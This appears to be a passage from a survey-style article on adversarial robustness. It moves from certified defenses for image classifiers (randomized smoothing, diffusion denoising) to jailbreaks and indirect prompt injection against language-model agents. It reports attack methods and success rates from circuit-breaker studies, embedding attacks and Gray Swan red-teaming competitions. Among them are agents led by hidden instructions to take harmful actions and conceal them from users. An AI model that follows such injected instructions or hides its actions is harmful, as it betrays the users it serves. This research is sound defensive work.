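The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With only two classes, *pB* is 1 − *pA* and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). For example, if σ is 0.5 and *pA* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

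In the proof for two classes, the noisy copies of the image form a cloud, and an alteration of size *r* shifts the whole cloud by *r*. The proof uses only the fact that *f* assigns class A to at least a share *pA* of the original cloud. The worst case is therefore the classifier that meets this condition but assigns class A to the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud.

By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(*pA*) from the original image, and the shift brings the center of the cloud closer to it by *r*. The share of class A is then

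$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). In the example, a shift of 1 reduces the share of class A from 99% to about 63%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to 50%. Since the worst classifier is itself consistent with everything known about *f*, nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

The proof holds for any *f*, so the network can be as large as the available computation allows. But it needs to recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 67% accuracy on unaltered images. With σ = 1.0, it had 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 and 44% accuracy on unaltered images. For scale, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 could mean changing 1,000 pixels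 by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower limit for *pA*, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The certificate is therefore statistical, unlike Wong and Kolter's deterministic proof. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about four times σ.

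### Smoothing with a denoiser

Because the classifier has to be trained on noisy images, an existing one can't simply be reused. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which Kolter also co-authored, puts a network that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the theorem can treat the two networks together as *f*. The method can also certify online image-recognition services without retraining them. However, its certified accuracy was lower than that of Cohen and colleagues.

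Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from them, provided better denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which Kolter also co-authored, combines a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier, and neither needs further training. The method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, removes the noise in a single pass and classifies the result.

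The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The third column gives the best certified accuracy among the other methods that Carlini and colleagues compared.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method by 2022 | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
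| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The advantage disappears at large radii, which require heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when little of the original picture is left, the diffusion model fills the gaps with features of another class. The usual many-step diffusion process made this worse, producing sharper pictures that were less faithful to the original.

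Their classifiers had also been trained on more data than earlier ones, which could explain part of the gain. To check this, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. After extra training on denoised images, it reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method without additional data. The extra training helps because denoised images differ from a classifier's usual training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses this mismatch.

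### Costs and limits

Certification usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues note that training on convex bounds can constrain a network so much that many of its weights become zero. Smoothing lets the network use all its weights, and a good denoiser keeps the drop in accuracy small when there is little noise. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used for ImageNet has 88.6% accuracy on its own. Smoothing reduces this to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest.

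Sampling is also slow, and Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. But a system can answer without computing a certificate each time, and a prediction from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could make it decline deliberately, even inside the certified radius, by altering the image to split the vote almost evenly. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

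For high-dimensional inputs, an ℓ2 guarantee implies only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 388ε. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers changing every value by only about 0.33/255, a sixth of the 2/255 that Wong and colleagues used for fast adversarial training on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof using the same class probabilities can extend the guarantee beyond the ℓ2 ball.

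They reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image produces a 56×56 image and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take about four times as much noise and have a radius about four times as large. This works only to the extent that neighboring pixels repeat information.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run networks, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware. In the 2026 competition, the organizers penalized one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, for being incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

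Even a correct certificate covers only the stated perturbation set. Researchers can widen the guarantee by certifying everything that a generative model can produce near a given image, much as Wong and Kolter did for training with their learned perturbation sets. One benchmark in the competition does this for handwritten digits slanted by a generator. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems in it, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. These proofs cover the slants that the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

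## From image classifiers to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only swap one token for another, so PGD's small steps do not work directly on text.

Norm balls have no good equivalent in text either. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. Attackers can usually write whatever they like, so there is no small set of perturbations for a certificate to cover.

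Success is also harder to define. A program can check whether an image classifier's label is correct, but a language model fails when its behavior breaks a rule, and someone has to judge that. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, write the test as

$$\mathrm{Judge}(R,\,P_{\text{harm}})=\text{true}.$$

Here *P*harm is the forbidden request, and *R* is the model's response to the attacker's altered version of it. The judge, often another language model, determines whether the response fulfills the original request.

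The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection. Someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them. Because an agent is a language model that can act through software tools, it may then delete a file or leak a password.

### The argument from precedent

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang, Kolter and colleagues found that automatically generated text could defeat the safety training of language models, including commercial models they had not used to generate the text.

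Zou and colleagues wrote that developers almost never used the best defenses for image classifiers because they took too much computation, substantially lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, and usually protected only against a narrowly defined attacker. Safety training may have the same problems, since it takes a model that can already produce harmful text and teaches it to refuse. They called this post hoc "repair" and recommended considering "rigorous wholesale alternatives".

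Nicholas Carlini, another co-author, gave a bleaker account in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very little progress, even though the problem had a precise definition and defenses were easy to test. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model. He expected researchers to claim robustness that nobody could check.

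Kolter conceded that text might be easier to defend. An image can have a million continuous values, whereas a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000 tokens, so the attacker has far fewer options.

Kolter is more optimistic. In the abstract of his ICLR talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (2025), he pointed to recent progress on jailbreaks. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, an onstage conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he said that nobody yet knew how to fix prompt injection, but that models were "actually legitimately" becoming more robust. He added that companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, because nobody will use an agent that occasionally publishes their financial records. Companies had less commercial reason to develop image defenses. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for real attackers who needed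 to make undetectable changes to images and found no convincing case.

Kolter has a stake in this question. He co-founded Gray Swan, which sells robustness testing to AI labs and protective filters to other businesses. The company gains customers when businesses think models are vulnerable. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, which benefits when businesses think models are becoming safer. He chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, which has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

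The three premises apply to language models to different degrees. Defenses still take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues found that many require heavy retraining, while others run the model several times or call a second model for each request. Large developers use adversarial training despite this. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and then used its attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In OpenAI's tests, one type of attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

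An early adversarially trained language model did fit the other two premises. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested R2D2, a version of the small open model Mistral adversarially trained against the 2023 attack. That attack succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests to R2D2 and 88.7% of those to the standard version, but a different attack succeeded on 68.7% of requests to R2D2. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10, while the standard version scored 7.60. The two versions also differed in their other training, which may explain part of that gap.

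### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues, again including Kolter, proposed a defense that targets the harmful output instead of the attack. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a representation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but Zou and colleagues argue that the representations behind that answer do not depend on the prompt. If they are right, defenders need examples of harmful outputs but do not have to anticipate every attack, which would avoid the problem of narrow threat models.

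The method, called circuit breaking, uses two sets of training text. One contains harmful responses, often with the user's request removed so that the model's existing refusal training does not interfere. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and examples that help the model keep refusing the right requests. The researchers freeze one copy of the model and train a small number of added weights in a second copy to minimize

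$$L=c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(r(x_s),r'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

Here *r* is the frozen model's representation and *r′* is the trained model's. *xs* is a harmful text and *xr* is a text from the retain set. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the representations of harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, when the penalty reaches zero. The second term keeps the representations of retain-set text close to the originals. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

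When the trained model starts to produce a harmful answer, its altered representations should stop it from continuing coherently. The method adds no computation when the model is in use.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over nine attacks and one test without an attack. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations.

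| Model | Safety training | Average attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | Cygnet | 0.8% | 8.21 |

The circuit breakers barely changed the MT-Bench scores, so robustness does not always require the large loss of performance seen in image classifiers. But the evidence for this robustness was weaker than it looked. One of the nine attacks works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker can adjust these numbers continuously, much like pixels. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

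Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found those figures suspicious, because an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues had listed the same warning sign for image defenses. A better search raised the attack's success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When Schwinn and Geisler also sampled 20 responses for each request and counted any harmful one as a success, both rates reached 100%. The automated judge made a few mistakes in the samples they checked by hand, but it missed harmful responses more often than it counted harmless ones as harmful.

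This attack matters mainly for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker who can only type text into a commercial chatbot cannot run it. It also broke three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler did not rerun the text attacks, so their result does not refute the other results in the table. But they mentioned that other evaluators were finding handwritten jailbreaks that worked against circuit breakers, which suggests that the text results were also too favorable.

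### Safety in pretraining

Circuit breakers still repair a model after it has been trained. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which Kolter co-authored, comes closer to the wholesale alternative that the 2023 paper called for. It changes the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection.

Removing harmful text from the collection and training only on the safe part made models easier to attack than training on everything. Adding harmful material rewritten in a safer form reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% with the raw data to 33.6%. The paper concludes that a model needs training data that presents difficult subjects in context and includes examples of ethical reasoning about them. Kolter similarly said in the *Fireside Chat* that removing all knowledge of biology from models would be neither workable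 nor right, since the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines.

The researchers measured these rates after further training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This is a useful test of whether safety lasts, because customers often fine-tune models for harmless purposes and can accidentally weaken the models' safety training. With the rewritten data alone, a third of attacks still succeeded, so the method also depends on its other changes to training.

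*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a later study by another group, supports starting early. The researchers added passages of safety reflection to the training text. Adding them during pretraining led to lower attack success rates than adding them only afterward. This held in all four versions of a medical safety test, though all four used the same general type of attack.

### Two public competitions

Small open models are convenient for experiments, but most people use much larger commercial ones. Gray Swan has tested these by paying members of the public to attack them. The table compares its 2025 competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), with the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Kolter was a senior author of the 2026 paper.

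| | 2025 competition | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Success requires | A policy violation | Usually a harmful action and concealment from the user |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. Comparing these rates doesn't show how much robustness changed, because the competitions used different models and scenarios and the second defined success more strictly. The first also included direct attacks, which succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect ones.

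Those last two figures are shares of user sessions, not of individual attempts. The overall success rate per session in 2025 was 12.7%, almost four times the rate per attempt. The 2026 figures also depend on what is counted, because participants could try an attack, see the response and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt, whether or not participants submitted it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

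Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates they measured as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. They did not study attackers who adapt over a longer exchange.

A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. On another Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would reach about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some scenarios are much harder to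 break than others.

The attacks often carried over between models, as they had in 2023. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues also compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation between models. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if capability made no difference. A moderate link is still possible, but these results give no reason to expect that more capable models will automatically be safe.

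Who trained the model mattered more than how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Similarly, in the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, although it was far larger. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, but the same company trained them all and may have put more safety work into the larger ones.

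The companies whose models were tested helped design and sponsor the competitions, and the 2026 paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Government involvement provides some balance. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped publish the results, and both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full set of attacks. Gray Swan also used the findings for marketing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) ends by inviting readers to schedule a demo of the company's products.

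### Newer models and automated attackers

Gray Swan planned to update the 2026 benchmark every quarter. By August 2026, Anthropic was using a benchmark of 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 scenarios, developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. This benchmark replaced the one from the 2025 competition, which had become too easy for Claude models. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time after one attempt and 5.5% after 15. Its successor, Opus 5, failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15.

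This comparison is better evidence of progress than the two competitions because both models faced the same test. But the attacks were collected in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the model can do better. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. Image researchers had already found that adaptive attacks could defeat defenses that did well on standard tests.

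In June 2026, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that Shade now found more successful attacks than human testers in a fixed time on a given set of tasks. They did not consider it superhuman in general. Ordinary frontier models make poor attackers because their safety training leads them to refuse, so Gray Swan trains specialized models on data from human testers. Tools like this partly address Carlini's worry that testing a language-model defense depends on people trying their best to break it. As with images, however, a failed attack does not prove that the defense works.

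The same interview described a competition in which participants could either trick a person with phishing or attack an AI agent that was using a web browser. Skilled participants fooled people 60% to 70% of the time, but found only a few successful attacks on the two or so most robust models. Fredrikson and Kolter did not conclude that those models were safer than people, because some tricks that would fool no person still work on models. Shade had also broken OpenClaw, a popular agent with broad access to its user's computer, in every real-life use they tried.

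They agreed that models are becoming more robust, but attributed this to training aimed at robustness and said that larger models are not automatically more robust. They compared perfect security to software without bugs, a good goal that nobody is likely to reach soon. Kolter's early work on images had aimed for certificates of robustness. Gray Swan instead aims for a better balance between security and usefulness, partly through Cygnal, a small model that checks what an agent reads and does.

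The software developer Simon Willison, who does not work for Gray Swan, reached a similar view that month. After all 6,000 attempts in one public challenge failed, Willison (2026) wrote that training against prompt injection seemed to make attacks much harder. He still advised against using agents wherever an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.
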